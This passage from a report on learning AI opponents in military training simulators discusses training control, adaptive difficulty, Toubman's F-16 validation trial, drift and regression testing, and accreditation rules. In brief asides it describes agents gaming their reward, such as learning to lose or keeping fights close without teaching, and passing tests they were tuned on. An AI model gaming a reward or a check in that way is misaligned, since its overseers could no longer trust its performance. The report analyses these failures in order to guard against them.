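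| Martian | More varied experience, but less training control and unrealistic behaviour | No benefit, the same problems with results, and unrealistic behaviour | A richer experiment, but results that are hard to explain, and unrealistic behaviour |

An opponent that keeps learning causes the most trouble for analysis. If analysts run 50 battles with an old radar and then 50 with a new one, the opponent will fight better in the second batch, and a good radar may look useless. Experimenters can tolerate more learning because they are looking for surprises.

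Petty's table covers only learning that continues during the runs, and leaves out the simpler case of offline learning, which finishes beforehand. The objections about control and repeatability are therefore objections to learning during the runs. Offline learning can also produce altered or Martian behaviour, but an instructor has a chance to notice it before any trainee does.

### Losing control of the lesson

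Training control is the instructor's ability to determine what trainees experience. In Petty's example, an instructor wants trainees to practise defending against a hasty attack, which a force launches with little preparation because speed matters more. But the opponent learns that hasty attacks are ineffective and dangerous, and uses another tactic. The new tactic may be sound and entirely within doctrine, but although the opponent has improved, the trainees don't get the practice the instructor intended.

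A learning opponent could quickly become less likely to use a tactic that trainees can defeat. Suppose an opponent has four tactics, each with a weight of 100, and learns by Toubman's version of dynamic scripting, in which each defeat lowers a tactic's weight by 25. Three failed hasty attacks would cut that tactic's weight to 25 and raise each of the others to 125 (ignoring fights in which the opponent used other tactics). The chance that the next fight begins with a hasty attack would drop from 25% to about 6%. The better trainees defend against hasty attacks, the sooner those attacks become rare. Weak trainees have the opposite problem, because an opponent that keeps winning with hasty attacks will go on using them after the instructor has moved to the next lesson.

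Petty's categories do not cover this version of the problem. The opponent in the example has only changed how often it uses the four tactics it started with. It has learned no new behaviour, so strictly speaking it is unchanged, and Petty's table lists no effect on training. An instructor who wants to keep control needs to know how often the opponent uses each tactic as well as which tactics it has.

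Petty mentions two further drawbacks that apply even when the opponent stays within doctrine. The opponent may become so good that it overmatches and discourages trainees. The many trials needed for learning can also be expensive to set up. Some developers who used Soar, a software architecture that can learn from experience, had left its learning unused for this reason. They expected their simulated forces to perform like experts from the start.

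An opponent that departs from doctrine also creates a risk of negative training, in which a trainee picks up a habit because it works against the simulated enemy, but the habit fails against the real one. Petty gives no measurements of this, but chess offers a partial parallel. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, studied the tournament results of tens of thousands of players between 1970 and 2000. Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe from 1977 but spread in the Soviet Union only after 1989, so the researchers could compare players with and without access to them.

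Practising against chess computers helped players improve. Western players got better after 1977, and Soviet players began to catch up after 1989. Only players who were weaker than the machines of their time benefited, and those with few people nearby to play against benefited more. But players with access to computers became worse at exploiting an opponent's blunders. Machines don't tire or lose concentration, so people who practised against them saw fewer careless mistakes. Early chess computers were also more useful opponents for a person playing White, and players improved more with White than with Black.

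The players got better overall, so this was not negative training in the full sense, but their improvement was in the kind of chess their opponent played. A simulated fighter that learns to win could cause the same gap in a pilot's skills, since mistakes lose fights and the fighter will learn to stop making them. Toubman told Roos, a technology journalist, that training opponents should occasionally make mistakes, as people do, and that developers want to add those mistakes themselves.

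### Opponents that win and opponents that teach

Rewarding an opponent for winning gives it no incentive to let trainees improve. *Motivating Physical Activity via Competitive Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes an experiment in which people played ten games against each of two robot opponents. One followed a strong handwritten strategy, and the other had learned its strategy through reinforcement learning. People's scores rose with practice against both, but the learned opponent held back their progress significantly more. They averaged 349 points against the learned opponent and 384 against the handwritten one, with top scores of 744 and 929. Seventy percent of the players considered the learned opponent more intelligent.

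These scores may understate what people learned from the tougher opponent, since the same skill earns fewer points against it. But an instructor who chose the opponent that seemed most intelligent would have chosen the one against which people showed less progress.

To teach, an opponent needs an estimate of the trainee's current skill, a target for what the trainee should be able to do, and a measure of learning to use as its reward. Suppose a trainee evades 95% of missiles fired from very long range, 60% from medium range and 5% from close range. An opponent rewarded for hits will always fire from close range, while one rewarded for teaching should choose the range that most improves the trainee's performance on a later test. That may well be medium range, where the trainee succeeds only some of the time, but only the later test can confirm it.

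The estimate of skill becomes harder to maintain if the opponent's own skill is changing. Many tutoring systems use Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method that updates the probability that a learner has mastered a skill after each success or failure. Suppose pilots who have mastered evasion survive 90% of shots and other pilots survive 20%. The system starts with a probability of 50% that this trainee has mastered it, and then a missile hits the trainee. Leaving aside anything the trainee learns from the attempt, the probability of mastery falls to

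(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 11%

Now suppose the opponent has been learning, and its shots have improved so much that skilled pilots survive only 60% of them and others 5%. The same hit is now weaker evidence against the trainee:

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 30%

A system that goes on using the old survival rates will underestimate its trainees and send them back to lessons they have already mastered.

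Adapting to a learner's performance is also easier than diagnosing the causes. *AI-Enabled Serious Games* (Tripathi and Kapralos, 2026) points out that a system can respond within seconds to a drop in accuracy without any model of why the learner is struggling. For example, a pilot who keeps getting hit may have misread the radar, or may have read it correctly and turned too late, but an opponent that simply backs off treats both problems the same way.

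Even a reward intended for teaching can go wrong. According to Tripathi and Kapralos, a system rewarded for accuracy might keep presenting similar scenarios that learners can solve from memory. If the reward includes the time learners spend on the program, the system may favour easy and engaging material. By the same logic, a simulated fighter rewarded for its trainees' victories could learn to lose, and one rewarded for close fights could keep every fight close without teaching the trainees anything.

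### What trainees remember and can use elsewhere

Researchers could find out whether learning opponents teach better by randomly assigning trainees to a learning opponent or a frozen one, then testing everyone some weeks later against an opponent none of them had met. No one seems to have published such an experiment with a combat simulator. Teng and colleagues recorded who won while people practised, which does not measure what they retained. Tripathi and Kapralos found that controlled studies of skill transfer over time are also scarce in the wider field of AI-based training games.

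The closest evidence comes from systems that adapt the difficulty of a task or the amount of help they give. *Understanding the Impact of Training on Performance* (Plott, McDermott and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army Research Institute, pooled earlier studies of training that gets harder as it goes on. Transfer, meaning how well people could apply what they had learned when tested, was 36% better when the difficulty rose in response to a trainee's performance than when it rose on a fixed schedule.

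Other results from the same analysis are less encouraging. The table gives them as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. A positive number means that the group whose training got harder did better.

| Circumstances | Effect on transfer (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Test immediately after training | +0.46 |
| Test after a delay | −0.36 |
| Test as difficult as the training | +0.21 |
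| Test on a similar but different task | −0.56 |
| Trainees without experience | +0.75 |
| No instructor present | +0.42 |
| Instructor present | −0.48 |

A school that tested its trainees on the last day of a course could conclude that the method worked, but it might conclude the opposite if it tested them later. These figures combine adaptive and fixed schedules, and the analysis divided only 15 estimates of *g* among all the categories, so the individual numbers are uncertain. The drop after a delay still deserves attention, because military trainees have to retain what they learned until they need it.

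Plott and colleagues also ran an experiment comparing the schedules. People planned on paper how to allocate unmanned vehicles to areas with different goals and expected enemy activity. One group always received hard problems, and a second received problems that got harder on a fixed schedule. For two other groups, the difficulty adapted to performance, starting at the easiest level for one group and the hardest for the other.

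The group that always faced hard problems made better plans than the fixed-schedule group in the second of the less familiar test scenarios. It also finished training in 57% less time than the adaptive group that started with easy problems, and 66% less than the one that started with hard problems. In the first test scenario, the fixed-schedule group considered more factors than the adaptive groups did. Plott and colleagues concluded that complex planning tasks may not benefit from adaptive difficulty.

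More recent work is more favourable, although it is hard to tell which part of the training deserves the credit. Dutta and Louis (2026), in *Adaptive Training for Nautical Rules of the Road*, randomly assigned 30 students to an adaptive or a non-adaptive simulator that taught them how ships avoid collisions. The adaptive group scored significantly higher on a ten-question test immediately after practice (p < 0.0001, meaning that chance alone would very rarely produce so large a difference). The adaptive simulator set the difficulty of each new scenario on a scale from 0 to 1 by the rule

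new difficulty = old difficulty + 0.05 × score

where the score also lies between 0 and 1. The rule can only raise the difficulty or leave it where it is, so a struggling student never gets an easier scenario. Students started at 0.2, and three perfect answers would take them out of the novice range, which ends at 0.33. The comparison group practised at novice level throughout. It also had to wait until the end of a quiz for feedback, whereas the adaptive simulator gave detailed feedback after every scenario. The higher scores could therefore come from harder practice or faster feedback, and a frozen simulator could provide both. The design did not include a delayed test.

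After trying both versions, 73% of the students judged the adaptive one more effective. Such preferences are a poor guide to learning. Dutta and Louis mention an experiment by Pham with two simulators for keyhole surgery. Participants strongly preferred the adaptive version, but the researchers found no significant difference in how well the two versions trained them.

*Adapting training in real time*, an experiment in *Military Psychology*, separated the effects of adaptation and difficulty more carefully. The difficulty changed during each scenario for one group, only between scenarios for another, and not at all for a control group. Changing it during scenarios improved performance, particularly for people who started out badly. The gains from changing it between scenarios seemed to come mainly from the average level of difficulty, which a school could also set by hand.

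There is weaker evidence that adapting the amount of help has lasting benefits. *Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement* reports a randomised trial of a learning game with 31 people in each group. The groups did not differ significantly on a first transfer test or on a delayed one. The delayed comparison included only 22 or 23 pairs of participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

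In all these studies, the designers decided in advance what could change, such as the number of ships in view or the amount of help. An opponent that learns new tactics can change what the trainee is practising, as in Petty's hasty attack, so even the positive results may not apply to such an opponent.

### When both sides improve

A learning opponent can also hide the progress of the people it trains. The Elo formula, which chess organisations use to rate players, shows how. If the trainee has rating *T* and the opponent has rating *O*, the trainee's expected win rate (leaving aside draws) is

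1 / (1 + 10^((O − T)/400))

Suppose both start the course at 1,500, so the trainee wins half the fights. The win rate at the end depends on how much each side has changed:

| Change in trainee's rating | Change in opponent's rating | Trainee's win rate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| +70 | +70 | 50% |
| +70 | 0 (frozen) | 60% |
| +70 | +140 | 40% |
| 0 | −70 | 60% |

The trainee's 70-point gain doesn't show in the results if the opponent has improved just as much. If the opponent improves faster, the trainee seems to get worse. In the last row, the trainee has learned nothing, but the results look like progress because the opponent has picked up bad habits. The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so no number of fights between these two can show which of them changed.

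The remedy is to test trainees against an opponent that does not change. The school saves a frozen copy of the opponent before the course and has trainees fight it at the start, at intervals, and some weeks after the end. If the opponent is a language model, the school has to save its notes too. Trainees should not practise against the test copy, or they will memorise it, and the learning opponent should not learn from the test fights.

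One trainee's results will still be noisy. If the true win rate is 50%, chance typically moves the result of 20 fights by about 11 percentage points in either direction, enough to hide a real improvement from 50% to 60% or to produce a false one. Over 200 fights, the typical error shrinks to about 3.5 points, so a school can judge a whole course more reliably than it can judge one pilot.

The Elo formula also treats skill as a single number, but a pilot who has learned to beat one opponent's usual tactic may have improved only against that opponent. Testing trainees against several frozen opponents with different styles, including some they have never met, makes it easier to distinguish general improvement from familiarity with one opponent.

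Comparisons between cohorts raise the same problem. Suppose trainees must win at least ten of 20 fights to pass, and the opponent gains 70 points by learning from the January class. A January trainee whose skill matches the original opponent's has a 59% chance of passing. An equally skilled March trainee wins 40% of fights on average and has about a 25% chance of passing, despite possibly having had better practice.

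The school would also be unable to evaluate its own teaching. If it introduces a new syllabus and the pass rate falls, the cause could be the syllabus or a change in the opponent. Petty describes the same problem of confounded results in analysis. Practice opponents can differ between classes if there is a good reason, but fights that count towards a grade or a comparison should use the same frozen opponents.

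### The case for free-thinking opponents

Training only against opponents that never learn also has a drawback. Garinet and Murphy (2026) argue in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education* that scripted exercises can reward pattern recognition. Officers who become familiar with an exercise's design learn how to succeed within it, but real adversaries learn, adapt and react. They cite an observer who demanded after a major exercise that nobody dismiss the opposing force, because its members are "free-thinking" opponents whose purpose is to surprise people and challenge their assumptions.

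Human role-players can do this, but they need experience, preparation and an instructor's constant attention. Garinet and Murphy see AI as a way to give more officers such opponents without replacing the instructors. Katsarov (2026) warns in *AI‑Driven Simulation For Officer Training* that predictable simulations may teach officers to follow procedures when they should be using judgement and initiative.

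Much of this supports using opponents that respond well, but they do not have to learn during the course. The players Gaessler and Piezunka studied improved by practising against machines that responded to every move, and the machines did not need to learn from them.

A frozen opponent may have no answer to a trick that a trainee has just invented, and a trick that works against it once will usually keep working. Trainees therefore learn to repeat the trick. Against an enemy that learns, an officer who finds a weakness has to decide whether to use it at once or save it for a more important fight, and has to notice when the enemy has adapted. Practice against a frozen opponent could therefore be negative training, which is the strongest reason to let an opponent learn from the people it fights.

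This reason matters little for beginners. Garinet and Murphy call standardised training an indispensable foundation, and Katsarov considers scripted exercises essential for basic knowledge. A trainee who has not yet learned to defend against a hasty attack needs to face several of them, and Petty's objection fully applies. Beginners are also the easiest for an improving opponent to overmatch.

Plott and colleagues found a related pattern when they pooled studies of exploratory learning, in which trainees work things out with little guidance. More freedom helped experienced trainees (*g* = +0.34) and badly hurt novices (−1.06). It also helped when the test was very different from the training (+0.16) and did slight harm when the two were similar (−0.13). Like free exploration, a learning opponent leaves trainees to deal with situations nobody has explained to them, though the two methods are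 not the same. If the comparison holds, a learning opponent would suit experienced people preparing for the unexpected.

Between these stages, when trainees know the procedures and start to apply them in whole missions, a set of different frozen opponents is probably the better choice, because it adds variety without taking control away from the instructor.

The case for opponents that learn is strongest in advanced exercises and wargames, where the objective is to practise dealing with surprise. Unexpected changes of tactics help with that, so losing some control over events matters less. The force of Petty's objection to behaviour outside doctrine depends on which enemy the exercise is meant to represent. A breach of doctrine may be the surprise officers need if the enemy is clever but unspecified. If the enemy is meant to be a particular air force, the same breach teaches even experienced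 officers something false about it. Martian behaviour is hard to justify in either case, because the officers will have to fight people.

Petty was more comfortable with learning that happens before people start training, and thought it particularly well suited to gathering knowledge for building behaviour models. Advanced courses could also use learning this way by updating the opponent only between classes.

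## Validating an opponent whose behaviour changes

A training school that updates its opponents between classes has to check that each new version is still fit to train against. This is difficult even for an opponent that has stopped learning. Engineers can compare a simulated missile's range with the real one's, but they have no similar measurement of whether a simulated enemy pilot fights sensibly. The Technical Cooperation Program's *Human Performance Modeling in Military Simulation* (2004), by defence researchers from Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, concluded that militaries seldom wrote explicit requirements for models of human behaviour and, when they did, rarely included metrics for telling whether a model met them.

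To validate machine-generated models, Toubman compared them with models that professionals wrote for training. If experts rate the two the same, Toubman treats the machine-generated models as valid for training too.

### Five steps and a trial with F-16 pilots

Toubman's procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a sample of professionally written behaviour models that show the desired behaviour.
2. Generate a second sample with machine learning.
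3. Have people fly against both kinds in a simulator.
4. Have experts rate the behaviour on a questionnaire.
5. Test whether the two sets of ratings are statistically equivalent.

The trial began with four models written by professionals. Each controlled four enemy aircraft and started from a different formation. Dynamic scripting then produced four more models with the same starting formations, so that neither group had an advantage from its position.

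Over three days, teams of four Dutch F-16 pilots flew against the models. Sixteen of the pilots were on active duty, with experience ranging from wingman to weapons instructor, and a former pilot filled in for one who had to leave early. They had read a briefing on the enemy's capabilities but did not know which models people had written. The scenarios came in random order, and each fight ended when one side had lost all four aircraft. Three teams completed all eight scenarios and two others completed nine fights between them, which gave Toubman 33 recordings of the pilots' displays and conversations.

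Five other F-16 pilots, all weapons instructors, then rated the enemy's behaviour from the recordings. Each was originally supposed to watch all 33 recordings in three hours, which left less than five and a half minutes per recording. Two instructors tried this beforehand and found it was not feasible, so Toubman kept only 16 recordings, from two teams that had flown every scenario, and gave each assessor ten of them.

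The two instructors had also been unable to judge how intelligent the enemy was, or how well it tested the pilots, without knowing how experienced the pilots were. Toubman told the assessors this, but not which kind of model they were watching.

The assessors scored nine questionnaire items from 1 to 5. Some items concerned specific behaviour, such as whether the enemy reacted to the zone that the pilots' missiles could reach, and others concerned overall realism or intelligence. Toubman had developed the procedure with subject matter experts and considered this an advantage over the study by Teng and colleagues, who did not explain which scores on their questionnaire would be desirable for training.

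### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test is a poor way to show that two things are alike. It assumes there is no difference, and a small trial rarely produces enough evidence to reject that assumption. Researchers who collected very few ratings could therefore find "no significant difference" between almost any two models.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the two kinds of model differ by at least a margin, δ, and the researcher has to find enough evidence to reject this. Toubman used a pair of one-sided tests, which calculate

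(d + δ) / SE and (d − δ) / SE

Here *d* is the average rating of the professional models minus that of the machine-generated ones, and SE is the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in *d*. The first value has to be high enough to rule out a difference below −δ, and the second low enough to rule out one above +δ. At the usual 5% significance level, both conditions are met exactly when the 90% confidence interval for *d* lies entirely between −δ and +δ.

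On item 8, about the enemy's intelligence, the professional models averaged 2.86 and the machine-generated ones 2.96. The interval for the difference, −0.448 to 0.246, lies entirely within the equivalence margin of ±0.677, so the ratings count as equivalent.

Item 3 asked how often the enemy came within "factor range", roughly close enough to matter. The average ratings were 3.18 and 3.92, and the interval for their difference runs from −1.251 to −0.225. The lower end falls outside the margin of 1.0, so the ratings may differ by more than the margin allows.

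Failing an equivalence test does not prove that two things differ, so Toubman followed up with an ordinary test for the items that failed. These are the results for six of the nine items:

| Item | Professional average | Machine average | 90% interval | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Enemy within factor range | 3.18 | 3.92 | −1.251 to −0.225 | 1.000 | Different |
| 4. Enemy threatened pilots as they fired | 2.26 | 2.71 | −0.866 to −0.032 | 0.800 | Undecided |
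| 6. Enemy reacted to the pilots' weapons zone | 2.75 | 3.33 | −0.953 to −0.214 | 0.725 | Different |
| 7. Enemy flew realistically | 3.82 | 3.70 | −0.247 to 0.483 | 0.697 | Equivalent |
| 8. Enemy's intelligence | 2.86 | 2.96 | −0.448 to 0.246 | 0.677 | Equivalent |
| 9. Enemy tested the pilots' skills | 3.81 | 3.63 | −0.122 to 0.502 | 0.604 | Equivalent |

Items 1, 2 and 5 were also equivalent, which makes six in all. Item 4 is undecided because the ratings were too uncertain to show equivalence and the ordinary test found no significant difference (p = 0.077). More ratings might have settled it.

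Toubman takes the higher scores on items 3 and 6 as a positive sign because they suggest that the machine-generated enemy was more challenging, but a more aggressive enemy is better only if the real force is that aggressive. The procedure also defines validity as equivalence, and Toubman accepts that these items do not support equivalence.

### How strong the evidence is

Toubman allowed differences of 0.59 to 1.0, which are wide margins for a scale whose lowest and highest scores are only four points apart. With a uniform margin of 0.5, only items 5, 7 and 8 would have passed, and item 9 would have failed by 0.002.

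Toubman calculated each margin from the ratings, using a formula called Juzek's δ. The margin is about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the ratings for eight of the items, and about 1.0 times for item 7, which had the fewest responses. The margin was therefore wider when the assessors' scores were more scattered. It would make more sense to base the margin on how large a difference would harm training, but nobody has measured that.

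A stricter margin would require many more ratings. If the two kinds of model were identical and the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.75, researchers would need about 107 ratings of each kind for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 0.3 points. Toubman had at most 28 ratings of the professional models and 24 of the machine-generated ones.

Those 52 ratings also came from only five people, who each watched several recordings. The statistical tests treat every rating as independent, but two instructors who watch the same fight are likely to give related scores, and so is one instructor who watches the same model twice. The usual correction divides the number of ratings by

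1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of ratings in each related group and ρ is the correlation within the group. There were eight models, so each received about 6.5 ratings. If ratings of the same model had a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure), the 52 ratings would be worth only about 20 independent ones, and the confidence intervals would be about 1.6 times as wide. Item 8 would still pass, though barely, with an interval of −0.67 to 0.46. Item 2 would fail.

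The assessors' agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.494 to 0.770. Toubman calls this moderate. However, it measures the reliability of an average over all five assessors. The corresponding figure for one assessor is

0.651 / (5 − 4 × 0.651) ≈ 0.27

so a school that relied on one instructor's opinion would have a much less reliable result. Even 0.651 may be flattering. The reported degrees of freedom fit 64 things that all five assessors rated, which is more than the number of recordings, so the calculation seems to have combined different questionnaire items. Assessors who all gave higher scores for flying than for intelligence would then appear to agree, even if they disagreed about which models were better.

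Some of the assessors' comments explain the disagreement. The assessors had learned to work with quantifiable measures and sometimes found it hard to rely on gut feeling. Several found the questionnaire item on realistic flight unclear or felt they lacked the means to judge it. One found some of the machine-generated manoeuvres interesting for training but unrealistic, because they brought no direct tactical advantage. Toubman had also tested the questionnaire only informally before the trial.

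Experts rated both kinds of model slightly below the midpoint for intelligence, so equivalence on that item means only that the machine-learned models matched opponents the experts had not rated highly. The trial also did not measure what the pilots learned.

Toubman concludes that the models are valid "to a moderate extent" and rejects converting six items out of nine into a percentage of validity. This seems fair. The trial is good evidence that dynamic scripting can produce opponents that experts find broadly comparable with existing ones, and pilots scrutinised these opponents far more than they do most learned opponents. Toubman knew of no earlier study that had validated machine-generated opponents for training in long-range air combat.

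### The fight after the last one tested

Toubman froze the machine-generated models after 80 simulated encounters, so the ratings do not cover any changes that further encounters would have produced.

One more encounter can change the opponent's behaviour, because the final models contained only the highest-weighted version of each state. Suppose one version of an evasive turn has a weight of 120 and another, in the opposite direction, has 110. Under Toubman's update rule, a single defeat could lower the leading version's weight by 25, putting it below the other. The aircraft would then turn the other way, which the assessors would never have seen it do. But the leading version could gain 200 points without any visible effect, so the size of a change in the weights is a poor indicator of whether the old ratings still apply.

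A school could repeat the whole three-day trial after every update, but 40 updates would then require 120 days of flying. Weapons instructors, who have other work, would also have to rate the results each time.

### What it costs to check every update

Computers can do part of this checking if people can define failure precisely enough. A school might treat a fight as a failure if the enemy leaves its assigned airspace, breaks a written rule of doctrine, or switches between attack and defence more than three times in ten seconds. The school can then run many simulated fights and count the failures.

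If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A school that sees no failures in 300 runs can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of 300 clean runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. For n clean runs, the upper limit at the same confidence is approximately 3/n.

Those runs test only one version of the opponent. If the opponent receives 40 updates and the school repeats the test after each one, the repeat tests will require 12,000 runs. At ten minutes each, the time limit in Toubman's simulated encounters, these runs would take 2,000 hours in real time, or 83 days without a break.

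A failure rate of 1% may still be too high, since it would mean an average of eight failures in a course with 800 fights. The 1% bound also requires that none of the 300 runs fail. A single failure raises it to about 1.6%.

Repeating the test has a further problem, because the 95% confidence applies to each version separately. If all 40 versions had a true failure rate of 1%, there would be an 87% chance of at least one completing its 300 runs without a failure. To reduce that chance to 5%, the school would need about 666 runs per version, or more than 26,000 in total.

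If the opponent learns within a session, this kind of check is impractical in real time, because the opponent may change after every fight and 300 runs take 50 hours. Before the session, the school would have to test every version the opponent could become. Even Toubman and colleagues' small rulebase allowed 256 different state machines per aircraft, so testing a single aircraft would take 76,800 runs, not counting tests of how two aircraft behave together.

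### Faster simulation

A simulation that runs 50 times faster than real time reduces the 2,000 hours to 40, and running it on ten computers in parallel reduces that to four. This makes overnight testing realistic if the software stays accurate at that speed, but some commercial packages do not.

But people cannot fly 50 times faster, so these tests use simulated pilots in place of trainees. Toubman's early scripts wavered, which showed that behaviour that may work against software can still be unfit for people to train against. If the simulated pilots never try a strange manoeuvre, a million clean runs don't show how the opponent will respond to one. The 1% bound holds only if fights with trainees resemble the fights in the test.

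One way to broaden the test is to vary its conditions systematically. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for people who test weapons and other military systems, requires them to specify the range of conditions over which they will validate a simulation. They must also describe important conditions they will not vary, because a simulation may be valid under some conditions and not others. The manual recommends spreading test points across the whole space of conditions and calculating in advance how many runs are enough. It does not apply to training, but a school could use the same methods to vary the trainees' skill, starting positions and number of missiles.

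### Regression tests

Software developers rerun a fixed set of tests, called regression tests, after each change to check that what used to work still works. For a simulated opponent, these would be short scenarios, each with a definition of acceptable behaviour. In the missile lesson, for example, the opponent should fire from long range and turn away. Another scenario might check that the opponent can still intercept bombers after two weeks without meeting any.

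Suppose a school has ten such scenarios and runs each five times after every update. Over 40 updates, that is 2,000 runs, a sixth of the original 12,000. Five runs of a scenario have a 97% chance of exposing a fault that occurs in half of its fights, but only a 41% chance of exposing one that occurs in a tenth of them.

Regression tests protect particular lessons well because instructors know what those lessons require. They miss whatever nobody thought to test, which is a serious weakness when people want the opponent because it can do unexpected things. A school can add a test whenever an instructor notices a problem, but some trainees will already have encountered it.

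The tests also lose their value if the opponent learns from them. An opponent that trains on the ten scenarios could behave perfectly in those and badly elsewhere, and the same can happen if developers keep adjusting it until it passes. The Department of Defense prohibits, in its testing manual, validating a simulation with data used to create, fit or train it. Under the same rule, a school could not train an opponent on Monday's fights and then count good results in those fights as evidence that the opponent is valid. It would need to reserve some scenarios and recordings for validation.

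### Measuring how much the behaviour has changed

Regression tests look for specific faults, while drift measures estimate how far an opponent's behaviour has moved from an earlier version. A simple one compares how often each version chooses each action:

D = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

Here p₁ is the probability that the old version chooses the first action, q₁ is the probability that the new version does, and so on for the other actions. D is 0 if the two versions behave identically and 1 if they never choose the same action.

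In the earlier example, the opponent starts with four equally likely tactics. After three failed hasty attacks, the probability of a hasty attack falls from 25% to about 6%, and that of each other tactic rises to about 31%. D is therefore about 0.19, which would alert the instructor that hasty attacks have become rare, even though the opponent has no new tactics.

A school can measure drift in more detail by giving both versions of the opponent the same recorded situations and comparing their choices. This is much quicker than flying whole fights. It also works for neural networks, whose weights people cannot interpret, and for language models, whose notes may change a lot without affecting their behaviour.

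A small average change can hide an important one. If the new version chooses differently in only five of 1,000 recorded situations, D is 0.005, but a missile may be approaching in all five. Conversely, a large change may be a harmless switch between two equally good turns. The measure also relies on recorded situations, and an opponent that has started to fight differently will soon get into situations that the recordings don't include.

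A school should compare every version of the opponent with the one that experts approved, as well as with the previous one, because small changes can add up. If each of 40 updates changes 1% of the opponent's choices, no single update looks alarming, but together they could change as many as 40%. The same can happen with expert ratings. With an equivalence margin of 0.677 points on a five-point scale, five versions in a row could each be equivalent to the one before, while the last differed from the original by as much as 3.4 points.

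The methods work better together. A school could measure drift and run its 50 regression tests after every update, then do the full 300 runs only four times during the course. This would take 3,200 runs, or about 11 hours on one computer at 50 times normal speed, but a rare fault could go unnoticed between full tests. The school would still need experts to watch some of the fights, because all of these checks could miss a manoeuvre that breaks no rule but makes no tactical sense, like the ones that puzzled Toubman's assessor.

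### US and NATO rules on changing a simulation

US policy divides the approval of a simulation into three parts. The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) defines verification as determining that a simulation accurately represents its developer's description and specifications. Validation determines how accurately it represents the real world for its intended use, and accreditation officially certifies it as acceptable for a specific purpose. In the missile lesson, a programmer would verify that the enemy fires at the specified range, an expert would validate that the real force would fire from there, and an official would accredit the model for that lesson.

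This instruction requires the department's organisations to verify and validate simulations throughout their life cycles, accredit them for specific uses, and record which version they checked. It has no separate provision for models that keep learning after approval.

Under the U.S. Air Force's *Verification, Validation and Accreditation (VV&A)* (2020), accreditation applies to a specific version of a model. If the model changes but its use stays much the same, staff must verify and validate the changes and determine how they affect that use. Where relevant, staff must also assess how the model represents each side's tactics and doctrine, which a learning opponent changes.

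The U.S. Army's *Management of Army Modeling and Simulation* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, makes an accredited simulation subject to reaccreditation when it is put to a new type of use, when a new reference version is released, or when its accreditation is more than three years old. Any change to the baseline configuration must go through a formal change procedure, and poorly documented changes to the reference version could invalidate earlier checks. Commercial products are subject to the same approval process, so a school cannot avoid it by buying its opponent from a vendor.

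These rules suit software released in numbered versions. They do not settle whether an opponent that adjusts its weights overnight counts as a new version. On a strict reading it does, and a school with 40 updates would face 40 new accreditation decisions. On a loose reading, the reference version is the learning program with its starting weights, and everything it learns later is normal operation. The opponent could then keep its accreditation for three years even as its way of fighting changed considerably.

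The strict reading is more convincing because the Department of Defense applies its requirements to a simulation's associated data as well as its software. Learned weights and a language model's notes are data that determine how the opponent behaves. The loose reading would also defeat the purpose of identifying which version was checked.

The work required by the strict reading depends on the kind of opponent. With dynamic scripting, staff can list the rules whose weights have changed and concentrate on the behaviour those rules produce. A single update to a neural network can change every weight, so validating the changes, as the Air Force requires, amounts to testing the whole model again.

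The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether simulations represent foreign forces accurately. If an opponent meant to represent a particular air force learns a new tactic from trainees, that representation has changed without the agency's involvement.

The rules allow lighter checks in some cases. The Department of Defense lets organisations tailor the process to the importance and risk of the decision a simulation supports. The U.S. Air Force applies its instruction to simulations that several organisations share or that take part in joint or networked exercises, and lets its major commands write their own guidance for other simulations. A practice opponent at one school may therefore need less scrutiny than one in a large joint exercise.

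Unlike the United States, which sets requirements, NATO makes recommendations. Its standards profile for modelling and simulation is a guide to choosing standards. A commercial directory of standards lists the September 2021 edition (NATO, 2021) as current. In the previous edition, NATO (2018) stated that it does not formally mandate the standards in the profile unless a separate standardisation agreement supports them. The British Defence Modelling & Simulation Office's *Defence Modelling & Simulation (M&S) Standards Profile (DMSP)* (2025) describes the NATO document as "informative rather than prescriptive".

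Britain's own profile lists a general guide to verification and validation, dating from 2012 and 2013, as current but not mandated. A British project that cannot comply with a listed standard must still seek a waiver. A multinational school that uses a learning opponent would probably have to rely on its member countries' rules to decide when an update needs a new approval.

The Air Force also allows officials to grant limited accreditation, which restricts how people may use a simulation. This may suit a learning opponent better than full approval or none. An official could accredit one frozen version for graded fights and allow the learning version only for practice by experienced pilots, with a new decision due after a fixed number of updates.

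## Limiting and supervising what agents learn

An official who approves an opponent for a fixed number of updates has to be able to count them. An opponent that changes after every fight could reach the limit in a morning, so the school needs to control when the opponent changes as well as what it learns.

### Learning something and using it

An agent can learn from each day's fights without immediately changing how it flies. The computer stores the fights and calculates new weights, while the simulated aircraft keeps using the old ones until, for example, the next month. In 2019, developers working with the Air Force Research Laboratory argued that simulated pilots should learn at a deliberate pace, with settings for how often an agent learns and how often it applies what it has learned. They wanted each cohort of human pilots to have a reliable training environment, and they expected people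 to distrust an opponent that changed faster than they could follow.

The two settings do different things. In the earlier example, with a penalty of 25 points per defeat, three failed hasty attacks cut the chance of another from 25% to about 6%. If the school lowers the penalty to 5 points, three defeats cut the chance only to 21%, but 15 defeats still cut it to about 6%. A class of ten pilots could inflict 15 defeats in an afternoon, so slower learning only postpones the problem.

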